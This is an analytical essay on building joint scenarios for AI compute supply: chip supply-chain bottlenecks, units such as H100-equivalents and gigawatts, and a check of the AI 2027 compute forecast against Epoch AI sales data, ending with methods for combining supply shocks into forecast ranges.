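# Joint scenarios for AI compute, chip supply and capability, and whether they model demand

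## What a compute scenario contains

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, housed by the thousand in data centres. A compute scenario describes how much compute the world or a single company will have in a future year, and the spending, chip production and grid electricity supply that led to that amount. Forecasters of AI progress use these scenarios because compute is one of the main inputs to a more capable model. They often publish low, middle and high cases.

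Suppose a forecaster builds a high case for next year by making three changes to her baseline, the path she expects if nothing unusual happens. Buyers spend twice as much on AI chips, factories make 1.5 times as many chips, and better algorithms double what developers get out of each chip. She multiplies the three changes, 2 × 1.5 × 2, and gets six times the baseline.

Six is far too high because she counted the extra spending and the extra chips separately, though they are much the same thing, since the money buys the chips. If factories make 1.5 times as many chips and buyers spend twice as much, each chip costs a third more, and the year's production is still only 1.5 times the baseline. That production also adds to an existing stock of chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power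 tripled in 2025, which means that two-thirds of the year-end stock was less than a year old. If the proportion is the same next year, 50 per cent more production gives 33 per cent more stock. She was right to multiply by the algorithmic gain, because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The answer is therefore 1.33 × 2, or about 2.7. This assumes that the factories could make the extra chips. If they had enough silicon but not enough memory, the 1.5 would be smaller too.

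### The supply chain

Several firms make each AI chip in sequence, and production grows only as fast as the slowest stage, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Most chip designers own no factories, including Nvidia, whose chips account for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. They send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on suppliers of machines and memory.

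Very few firms operate at most of these steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud computing scores 1,410, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory attached to an AI chip, scores 4,174, advanced packaging scores 8,100, and leading-edge lithography scores 10,000.

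| Step | What happens there | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Extreme ultraviolet light prints circuit patterns on silicon | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker |
| Logic wafers | A factory turns discs of silicon into processors | TSMC, for nearly all leading-edge AI chips |
| HBM | Memory makers stack the chips that feed data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
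| Advanced packaging | Logic and memory become one working AI chip | TSMC, with close to 90 per cent by Akimitsu's count |
| Data centres | Operators house, connect and cool the chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's count |
| Electric power | Power stations and grids supply the site | No single firm; it varies by region |

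The bottleneck is the input whose capacity limits output at a given time, and it changes over time. Epoch AI judged that it was perhaps HBM in late 2025. Microsoft had trouble further down the supply chain in October 2026, when it cut its planned capital spending for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026), so the lower spending reflected limited supply rather than weaker demand.

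A calculator on a Stanford course page applies the slowest-link idea by setting supply growth to the lowest growth rate among chips, memory, energy and networking. This is closer to the truth than multiplying the inputs together, but still not quite right, because an input with spare capacity can grow slowly for years before it limits supply. Scenarios should compare the inputs' capacities and use growth rates only to work out how those capacities change.

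Spare capacity also depends on who else uses the input. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took over 90 per cent of both the world's HBM and the capacity for CoWoS, the packaging process that frontier AI chips need, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic. AI buyers could therefore in principle get more logic wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and other electronics, but they had few other buyers to outbid for packaging.

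### H100-equivalents, gigawatts and FLOP

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of AI computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100e by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The peak rate of Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

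A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. FLOP measure work done, while H100e measure the capacity to do it, much as kilowatt-hours differ from kilowatts. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to do this at full rated speed, and longer in practice because chips run below their rated speed.

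The power a data centre can draw is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a whole facility draws roughly twice what its chips do, so one gigawatt runs about 710,000 H100s. Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and is rated at 400 watts in Epoch AI's sales records, so a gigawatt of A100s comes to only about 390,000 H100e.

As newer chips replace older ones, computing power grows faster than power consumption. OpenAI is the best example because it has disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts into H100e. The last column is simple division.

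| End of year | Power (GW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

Over the two years, power grew by a factor of 9.5 and compute by a factor of 17, or roughly threefold and fourfold each year. A forecaster who applied the growth rate in gigawatts to a count of H100e would get little more than half the correct figure. Applying the H100e rate to electricity would predict a power shortage that better chips would have avoided.

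Counting chips is even worse, because the computing power per chip changes. Shipments of Google's TPUs through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65 per cent in units between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. H100e is also an incomplete measure of usefulness, since it leaves out memory and the links between chips. The same page puts growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) at 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power. A scenario about how many AI agents the world can run would need the larger number, or at least a measure other than H100e.

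### Stock, production and the present scale

The compute stock is all the AI chips installed at a given date, and annual production is the number of chips that factories make in a year. The stock is harder to estimate than sales because chips take time to install. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running at that date if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI's estimate of world capacity on 31 March 2026 is 20.2 million H100e, which fits the one-quarter lag. These estimates are based on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most of the ranges in the sales database extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

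The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Production, measured by the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI in October 2026. In 2023 it grew about sixfold.

A stock that tripled to 20 million H100e in 2025 must have gained about 13 million that year. If production then stayed flat, another 13 million would arrive in 2026, and the stock would grow by two-thirds. If production rose to 2.5 times its 2025 level, the stock would reach about 53 million, or 2.7 times where it began. A shortfall in production therefore reduces the stock by a smaller percentage, so the same shortage will look milder in a scenario that reports the stock than in one that reports production.

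Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan capital spending of $720–740 billion for 2026, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their October guidance. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. This spending covers land, buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses as well as AI chips.

### Forecasts, scenarios and shocks

A forecast comes with a probability, such as a 70 per cent chance that the stock passes 100 million H100e by a certain date. A scenario is a consistent story about how things could go, and often has no probability. In a small scenario that Epoch AI calls naïve, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. The exercise shows roughly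 when the two companies would run out of other people's chips to rent, but not how likely that is.

Both growth rates in this scenario are exogenous, meaning the forecaster fixes them in advance. If they were endogenous, the model would compute them from other quantities. OpenAI's purchases would depend on its revenue and the price of chips, and the world total would depend on what such purchases pay for. A model like this includes demand, but it is much harder to build.

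A shock is an upward or downward departure of one input from its baseline path. The three memory makers shipping less HBM than planned would be a downward shock, and a packaging plant opening a year early would be an upward one. A joint scenario combines two or more shocks at the same time, such as an HBM shortage in a year when buyers raise their budgets. Something like this happened when memory was very tight in late 2025 and the four companies then raised their 2026 spending plans from more than $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion now.

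### How prices and revenue feed back

When buyers with larger budgets meet a shortage, the price rises, and two numbers govern what follows. The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. If a cloud company buys 5 per cent fewer chips after a 10 per cent price rise, its elasticity is 0.5. The elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in the quantity offered when the price rises by one per cent, so memory makers who ship 2 per cent more HBM after the same price rise have an elasticity of 0.2. (Both examples are invented; evidence on the real values is a matter for later.)

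Supply elasticity depends heavily on lead time, the delay between a decision to add capacity and the day it works. In May 2025, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to start earning revenue from delivered hardware. By the end of that year it needed only weeks. A new chip factory takes years. The same price rise may therefore add almost no supply within six months but a good deal within four years.

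Price feedback is the loop in which scarcity raises the price, which reduces purchases and draws in supply. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the price of an hour's use of an AI chip had risen by about 30 per cent that year. By then xAI had agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, some 300,000 H100e, and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. The deal increased Anthropic's supply but not the world's, because the chips were already installed. A scenario for one company can therefore need a quite different supply elasticity from a scenario for the world.

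Akimitsu doubts that the price of upstream inputs matters much, because an input such as a refined mineral makes up so little of the final product's cost that a higher price has little effect. The danger is losing the input altogether. This seems right for gallium but doubtful for memory. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings, put memory at nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component cost. Buyers also pay the designer's margin, so memory's share of the final price is smaller, but it is not negligible.

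Investment feedback is the loop in which more capable AI raises actual or expected revenue, which funds more compute. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google. The loop has begun to strain the cash flow of the companies that build the data centres. According to a June 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Chittum reports that Amazon's free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Once capital spending exceeds operating cash flow, companies have to draw on reserves, lenders or shareholders to fund further growth, in the expectation of future revenue.

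## Forecasting the world's stock of AI chips

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides a detailed baseline to which forecasters can add shocks. Dean published it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence by the end of 2027. He expected the world's stock of AI chips to grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. More than half of that period has passed, so we can check much of the forecast against sales.

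### How AI 2027 reached 100 million

Dean divides growth into improvements in chips and increases in the number made. Computing power per unit of silicon area grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, a trend he takes from Epoch AI, and he expects total silicon area to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year as factories make more chips. He uses area because newer chips are physically larger. For example, he expects Nvidia's R200 to have six times the computing power of an H100 on about 2.4 times the silicon. That is a gain of 2.5 times per unit of area over three years, which matches the annual factor of 1.35.

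The product of 1.35 and 1.65 is 2.23, which he rounds to 2.25. At 2.25x growth per year, 10 million H100e in March 2025 becomes 93 million, or about 100 million, two and three-quarter years later in December 2027. His yearly figures follow the same logic.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Computing power per unit of area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
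| Year's production (million H100e) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Stock at year-end (million H100e) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

Each production figure is the area times the computing power per unit of area, so 9 million times 1.22 gives 11 million H100e in 2025. Computing power per unit of area would reach 2.2 in 2027 on the old trend, but Dean uses 2.4 because he expects AI to help design specialised chips that year. The increase adds only about 5 million of the 60 million H100e produced in 2027, so one can reject AI 2027's story about AI capability and still use nearly all of its chip forecast.

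Dean applies 2.25x, a growth rate for production, to the stock as well. This works if production has grown at about that rate for several years, because the stock then settles at 1.8 times the latest year's production. His 2024 figures are close to that ratio, with a stock of 8.5 million and production of 5 million. After a sudden shock, a forecaster has to add up production year by year instead.

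### Where the 1.65 comes from

Dean expected advanced packaging and HBM to limit chip production until the end of 2027. TSMC had reportedly expanded its packaging capacity 2.5x from 2023 to 2024 and announced plans for 1.6x a year through 2026. HBM makers had also expanded capacity 2.5x, and SK Hynix projected 1.6x growth in demand from then on. Dean thought both industries would beat their plans and double capacity each year.

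He then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Packaging was moving towards stacking chips in three dimensions, and HBM makers were going from stacks of 8 memory layers to stacks of 12 and 16. With these changes, more parts fail and factories lose time converting their production lines. Two divided by 1.2 is 1.67, or roughly 1.65.

Dean raises the companies' 1.6x to 2x, then lowers it to 1.65x, so his two judgements nearly cancel out, but the forecast is very sensitive to each. If TSMC and the memory makers only met their plans, and the manufacturing difficulty were as he supposed, chip area would grow 1.33x a year and the stock would reach about 50 million H100e by the end of 2027. If they doubled capacity and the difficulty never appeared, the stock would reach about 154 million. Production also follows the slower of the two inputs, so a shortfall in either would lower the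 total, and both would have to grow faster than expected for production to beat the forecast.

This supply forecast also includes a forecast of demand. Dean doubted that TSMC would expand packaging very aggressively because TSMC expected AI demand to grow by 50 per cent a year. Packaging capacity in 2026 therefore depends partly on how much demand TSMC's managers expected a year or two earlier.

Dean expected logic wafers to slow the growth of AI chip production only after 2027, from 1.65x to about 1.25x. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's two most advanced production families in 2023, some of which ran at only 70 per cent of capacity. He thought that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 per cent of that capacity by 2027, without counting new factories. The exact year seems to me the least certain part of the argument,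 since AI buyers with 40 per cent of the wafers could still bid for the rest.

### A slower forecast to 2031

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, runs four years further. It projects that data-centre power will grow from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. Annual growth falls from 3.4x in the past to about 2.2x today and 1.25x by 2031, mainly because ASML cannot supply enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

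Dean and Europe 2031 both forecast 1.25x growth, but in different quantities. Dean's figure is growth in the area of chips made each year, which combines with his 1.35x efficiency gain to give 1.69x growth in computing power. Europe 2031's is growth in the total power capacity of data centres. In Dean's table, the power needed per H100e falls from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 in 2027, so each gigawatt supports about 1.24 times as much computing every year. If that continued, 1.25x growth in gigawatts would mean about 1.55x growth in H100e. The two forecasts of slower growth are therefore quite close, but not identical.

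Past growth rates and regional shares also depend on the unit. The slowdown that Europe 2031 describes comes from an Epoch AI chart of power capacity. Computing power has grown faster than power capacity, by about 3.3x a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5 per cent of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but about 5 per cent in H100e, because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

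Both forecasts come largely from one source. Europe 2031 draws on the AI Futures Project, the research group that published AI 2027, and gives the group's 2025 estimate as 435 GW by 2030. An early draft of Europe 2031's forecast put the group's newer estimate at 300 GW by 2030. The forecasters then fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens towards a ceiling, and got 373 GW for 2031. The 2031 figure therefore extends the AI Futures Project's forecast by one year along the curve, so its agreement with that group's views is not independent support.

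The new forecast of 300 GW is 31 per cent lower than the old one of 435 GW. Forecast growth probably fell by more. Dean's table has AI data centres needing 15 GW in 2025, while Europe 2031 starts from 30 GW. If the 435 GW belongs to the same series as Dean's 15 GW, the old forecast was for 29-fold growth in five years and the new one is for tenfold growth.

The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, with a supplement on compute. The scenario is a poor baseline. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and any path for compute after 2029 depends on an agreement that year between the United States and China to stop racing and delay superintelligence until 2040. The 300 GW figure is more useful here, but it is second-hand and comes from a draft.

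### The lithography limit

Europe 2031 checks its total against the number of EUV machines. The forecasters assume about 700 machines by 2031, which could in theory make chips for 780–870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards. Some machines make chips for phones and other products, so the forecasters allow half the output for AI, or 390–430 GW. Their forecast of 373 GW is below that range.

The numbers build on the work of Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel expects ASML to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. According to Wallstreetcn's (2026) summary of his argument, each gigawatt requires about 3.5 EUV machines, and ASML makes about 70 machines a year now, rising to about 100 by 2030.

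These figures reproduce Europe 2031's range if it takes 3.5 machines to make a gigawatt's worth of chips in a year. Deliveries rising from 70 to 100 machines a year total about 425 over five years. A fleet that ends at 700 machines would therefore have started at about 275 and averaged roughly 490. Over six years, that fleet could make about 840 GW worth of chips.

The world already had 30 GW at the start, so the EUV machines need to supply only 343 GW, plus replacements for old chips. Ignoring replacements, AI would need 39 to 44 per cent of all EUV output over the six years. Epoch AI's figure for the largest designers' share of advanced logic in 2025 is much lower, at 12 per cent, though it is not quite the same measure. The forecast passes the test because of the assumption that AI gets half the machines. Reaching that share would mean taking a very large amount of capacity from phone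 and computer makers.

Adding up six years also hides when the machines arrive. In 2026, about 275 machines could make chips for 79 GW. Growing 2.2x from 30 GW would require 36 GW of new chips, so AI would need nearly half of all EUV output this year, around four times its 2025 share of advanced logic. I doubt this is happening. More likely, 3.5 machines per gigawatt is wrong for the chips made today, or the 30 GW includes capacity that the chip count does not. Either way, anyone who uses the lithography limit in a scenario should apply it year by year and state which chips the machines-per-gigawatt figure describes.

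Recent evidence suggests that lithography machines are scarce. In October, ASML raised its sales forecast for 2026 and said that it could not meet all demand for the next two years because of the surge in AI investment, according to Äripäev's *Kiibisektori võtmetegija ASML tõstis müügiprognoosi* (2026). This is consistent with lithography limiting chip production in the late 2020s, but it does not show that wafer supply limits AI chip production now, because a machine that ASML fails to deliver this year would have added to output only after it was installed.

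Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt argue in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* that a shortage of skilled people will probably keep cumulative compute capacity below 10³⁶ FLOP by 2034. Dean's whole stock of 100 million H100e, running at full rated speed, would need about 160,000 years to perform that many operations. The limit may matter for some theories about how much compute transformative AI requires, but it doesn't affect a forecast of the chip stock for 2027 or 2031, so such a forecast can leave it out.

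### Comparing the forecast with chip sales

Dean's unit and Epoch AI's are nearly the same. Dean defines an H100e by total processing performance, which for the H100 is its rate of 8-bit operations multiplied by eight, or about 15,800. Epoch AI compares the 8-bit rates directly. But Dean excludes chips that score below 4,000, such as Google's TPU v5e, Nvidia's H20 and Amazon's first Trainium chips, which together made up about 14 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales records for the first three quarters of 2024.

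The comparison below includes those chips. The 2026 figures assume that full-year production is 2.5 times that of 2025, in line with Epoch AI's trend, and that chips take one quarter to install.

| Million H100e | Dean, April 2025 | Epoch AI's data, with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Production in 2023 | 2 | 1.3 (Nvidia and Google only) |
| Production in 2024 | 5 | About 5 |
| Production in 2025 | 11 | About 13 |
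| Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 | About 7 sold |
| Stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 20 sold, 16 running |
| Stock, end of 2026 | 40 | 53 sold, 42 running (projected) |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 looks very good. His 18 million lies between the number sold and the number running, and it differs from each by less than Epoch AI's own uncertainty. But his starting figure was too high and his growth rate was too low. His forecast stock grew 2.1 times in 2025, while Epoch AI's estimate tripled.

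Most of the error in the starting point seems to come from overestimating Google's chips. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and that this was 60 per cent of the market, which leaves 0.8 million for everyone else, mostly Google. Epoch AI's records show 1.1 million for Nvidia but only about 0.2 million for Google. The true total for 2023 is somewhat above 1.3 million, because the records for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, but these companies are unlikely to account for the difference. The mistake was about past shipments, at a time when few people had good data on Google's chips, and has nothing to do with prices or demand in 2025.

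The accuracy of Dean's forecast for 2026 depends on whether "stock" means chips running or chips sold. His figure of 40 million is almost exactly the number that would be running at the end of the year, and a quarter below the number that would have been sold. He describes it as cumulative H100e "available", which is closer to chips running. Compared with cumulative sales, his forecast would look much too cautious.

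Dean's forecast looks worse in gigawatts than in chips. Dean expected AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025, and Europe 2031 puts the actual figure at about 30 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports just over 10 GW in January 2026. These figures cannot all measure the same thing. The 10 GW is probably for chips alone, because the sales records multiply the number of chips by their rated wattage. Doubling it to include the rest of the facility gives over 20 GW. Dean allowed 1,000 watts for each H100 in a data centre, but doubling the chip's rating gives 1,400. His count of chips was about right, so his error in gigawatts came mostly from underestimating the power needed for cooling, networking and other equipment.

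### Packaging, memory and wafers since 2025

Errors in the inputs can cancel out and leave the total correct, so it helps to check the inputs too. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which accompanies a dataset on chip components, collects analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS packaging.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
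| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4x |

Dean's annual doubling was close for 2025 but looks too high for 2026. Over the two years, capacity grows by a factor of 2.67 at the midpoint, compared with 4 if it doubled each year and 2.72 if it grew by a factor of 1.65 each year. Dean's figure of 1.65 included a deduction for difficulty, yet it nearly matches the growth in raw capacity before any such deduction. His optimistic and pessimistic assumptions offset each other, as they did in his original forecast.

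A year's output depends on average capacity during the year. If TSMC adds capacity steadily, that average grows by a factor of 2.1 in 2025 and 1.6 in 2026. Applying Dean's method to 2026 with the newer figures means multiplying 2025's 13 million H100e by 1.58 for packaging, dividing by 1.2 for difficulty and multiplying by 1.34 for better chips. The result is about 23 million H100e, close to his original 25 million and well below the 33 million that 2.5x growth would give.

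If sales stay on trend for the full year, something in the method is therefore too pessimistic. To get 2.5x growth from 1.6 times as much packaging, each packaging wafer would have to carry 1.6 times as much computing power as in 2025. New chip designs could account for some of that increase. The deduction for difficulty may also have been too large, other companies may be doing more of the packaging, or TSMC, which does not publish its capacity, may have more than analysts think. I don't see how to tell these explanations apart with the available data. They all concern physical output, and I don't include a lack of demand because Microsoft was short of capacity in 2026.

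Even the physical growth of HBM is unclear. Epoch AI puts the market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, which is 1.9x growth and close to Dean's raw figure of 2x. But these figures depend on price as well as quantity, and newer generations of HBM are priced differently from older ones. If the average price per gigabyte rose by 20 per cent, the quantity grew only 1.6x. The growth rate also depends on the dates compared. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, the market grew 1.5x, partly because sales had jumped at the end of 2024 and fell back afterwards.

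Logic wafer output grew much faster than Dean expected. He assumed that TSMC would expand advanced capacity by about 15 per cent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's combined output of 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre wafers, the most advanced types used for AI chips, rose 53 per cent, from 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025. Part of the difference may be due to idle capacity returning to use, which raises output without any new factory.

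Price could also explain a little of the gap. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed constant price, $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer. If TSMC raised its prices, some of the apparent growth in wafers is growth in price. Epoch AI's estimates for 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 are 4 to 13 per cent higher than SemiAnalysis's separate estimates, depending on the quarter. An error of this size is too small to explain the difference between 53 per cent and 15 per cent. Output therefore exceeded Dean's assumption about capacity, which supports his view that wafers were not the limit in 2025.

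The same problem of price and quantity affects the main sales figures. Epoch AI estimates chip shipments partly from the revenue that designers disclose. Its records list an H100 at $25,000 in every quarter from 2022 to 2024. If the real price in some quarter was 10 per cent higher, the same revenue represents about 9 per cent fewer chips than the records show. Dean's forecast for 2025 was 15 per cent below Epoch AI's estimate of production, and a modest error in prices could account for much of that. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether factories made more chips than he expected or buyers paid more for them.

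Buyers probably turned out to be richer or keener than Dean assumed. He expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026, but the four largest spenders alone plan to spend $720–740 billion that year, although not all of it on AI. Dean expected growth in chip supply to come from "sustained trends in demand" from AI developers, but he based his production figures on factory capacity, so higher spending would not change them.

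### Forecasts in dollars

Market researchers usually forecast revenue instead of the number of chips. Omdia, one of the larger firms, forecast $151 billion of sales of AI chips for data centres in 2029 and later forecast $286 billion for 2030. The two forecasts are not directly comparable because they cover different years. Assuming 10 per cent growth from 2029 to 2030, the older forecast would imply $166 billion in 2030, and the newer one is 72 per cent higher.

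The older figure of $151 billion in 2029 looks low compared with sales that had already happened. Multiplying the chips in Epoch AI's records by their listed costs gives about $29 billion for the third quarter of 2024, or $116 billion a year. Sales would have had to grow only 30 per cent over five years to reach the forecast. The two sources may count different products, and Epoch AI lists Google's chips at roughly what Google pays for them, but these differences are unlikely to make the forecast plausible.

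Omdia's error is harder to identify because its headline totals are for revenue, and the same revenue can buy very different amounts of compute. In Epoch AI's records, one H100e costs $25,000 as an H100, about $4,400 as one of Google's TPU v6e chips and about $80,000 as an H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. A forecaster could therefore predict low revenue either by expecting buyers to move quickly to Google's chips, which would mean a great deal of compute, or by expecting companies to lose interest in AI, which would mean very little.

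Even the higher forecast is hard to reconcile with AI 2027. If the market in 2027 were no larger than the $286 billion Omdia forecasts for 2030, and factories made the 60 million H100e Dean forecasts for 2027, the average H100e would sell for less than $4,800. Dean estimates a cost of $15,000 per H100e in 2027, though this covers the data centre as well as the chip. Either the price of computing power falls much faster than he expected, or one of the two forecasts is wrong about the number of chips.

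## Combining several shocks into one scenario

Dean's forecast gives one figure for each year. To turn such a baseline into a range, a forecaster lists the shocks that could move it, estimates the size of each, and chooses a rule for combining them. The rule can affect the range more than the shocks do. Suppose three inputs could each turn out anywhere between half and double their expected value. With a baseline of 100 million H100e, the resulting range can be 12.5 million to 800 million or 41 million to 115 million, depending on the rule.

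### Shocks and their sizes

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives several credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend. Investors could change their minds, governments could regulate tightly, chips or energy could run short, or AI could take over much of AI research. Few of these shocks have a published estimate of their size, but a national project does.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, asked what would happen if the US government pooled the country's private AI compute and spent as large a share of GDP on it as the Apollo programme took at its peak (0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion a year). Three years of such spending would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue and got 27 million H100-equivalents in the US by the end of 2027, and a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline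 figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend.

This project would add much less to the world's chip stock than to the largest training run. The $244 billion a year is close to what US companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware, so the project mainly changes who uses the chips. Pooling alone would multiply the compute of the largest project by four or five, which Berg and Ho count as about a year of progress. A forecaster can use that factor in a scenario about the largest training run, but the factor for the world's stock should be close to one unless the government also pays for new factories. Berg and Ho leave out the price increases that such a large buyer would cause.

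Berg and Ho's figure of 27 million is already out of date. On current trends, chip designers will have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. Epoch AI finds that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US. At that share, the US would have about 38 million of them. It is therefore likely to pass 27 million a year early without a national project, partly because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips.

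Faster production of chipmaking tools would be an upward shock to the factories themselves. At Patel's ratio of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, ten more machines would make the chips for about 3 GW of extra capacity each year, provided memory and packaging kept up. Buyers evidently want this, as large customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

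The effect of export controls depends on whose compute the scenario describes. Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM, worth $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new US controls closed that market. That was nearly 8 per cent of the $18 billion in HBM sold worldwide that year, although some of it was probably stockpiling. Epoch AI found that by the second half of 2025 the four largest US designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM supply. The controls were a downward shock for Chinese chipmakers and an upward one for American chipmakers, so they probably affected the world total much less than they affected either group.

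Limits on grid connection are another downward shock. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the US has enough electricity for its data centres but cannot get it to them. Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether AI training could keep growing until 2030 found that new power plants waited an average of five years to connect to the US grid, and that new transmission lines took about ten years to complete. The study also describes a dispute over Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which two utilities wanted to hold Amazon to the 300 megawatts it was already buying. Losing the other 660 megawatts would seriously affect Amazon's plans, but they would run only about 470,000 H100s, equal to about 3 per cent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025.

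Berg and Ho name a war over Taiwan as a risk to Nvidia's supply but don't estimate its effect. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. If production keeps growing 2.5 times a year, factories will make about 81 million H100e in 2027, and cumulative sales will reach about 134 million. If TSMC, which does close to 90 per cent of advanced packaging, made nothing that year and everyone else carried on as planned, the year's production would fall by about 90 per cent and cumulative sales would reach only about 61 million, less than half of what they would otherwise be.

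### Multiplying the shocks

For example, a forecast might have a baseline of 100 million H100e, the product of three uncertain inputs: the number of packaging wafers, the number of chips each wafer yields, and the computing power of each chip. The forecaster gives each input a 90 per cent range from half to double its baseline value, with a 5 per cent chance of less than half and a 5 per cent chance of more than double.

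The easiest way to get a high case is to set every input to its high extreme. Doubling all three inputs gives 100 million × 2 × 2 × 2, or 800 million, and halving them all gives 12.5 million. This range is much wider than a 90 per cent range, though it can be mistaken for one. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three at least double is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 8,000.

The real 90 per cent range depends on how the inputs are distributed. A common choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a bell curve, so doubling is as likely as halving. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Measured in doublings, each input ranges from −1 to +1. Because the inputs are independent, the squares of their spreads add, so the combined range is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73 doublings either way. Two to the power of 1.73 is about 3.32, so the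 range is about 30 million to 332 million H100e.

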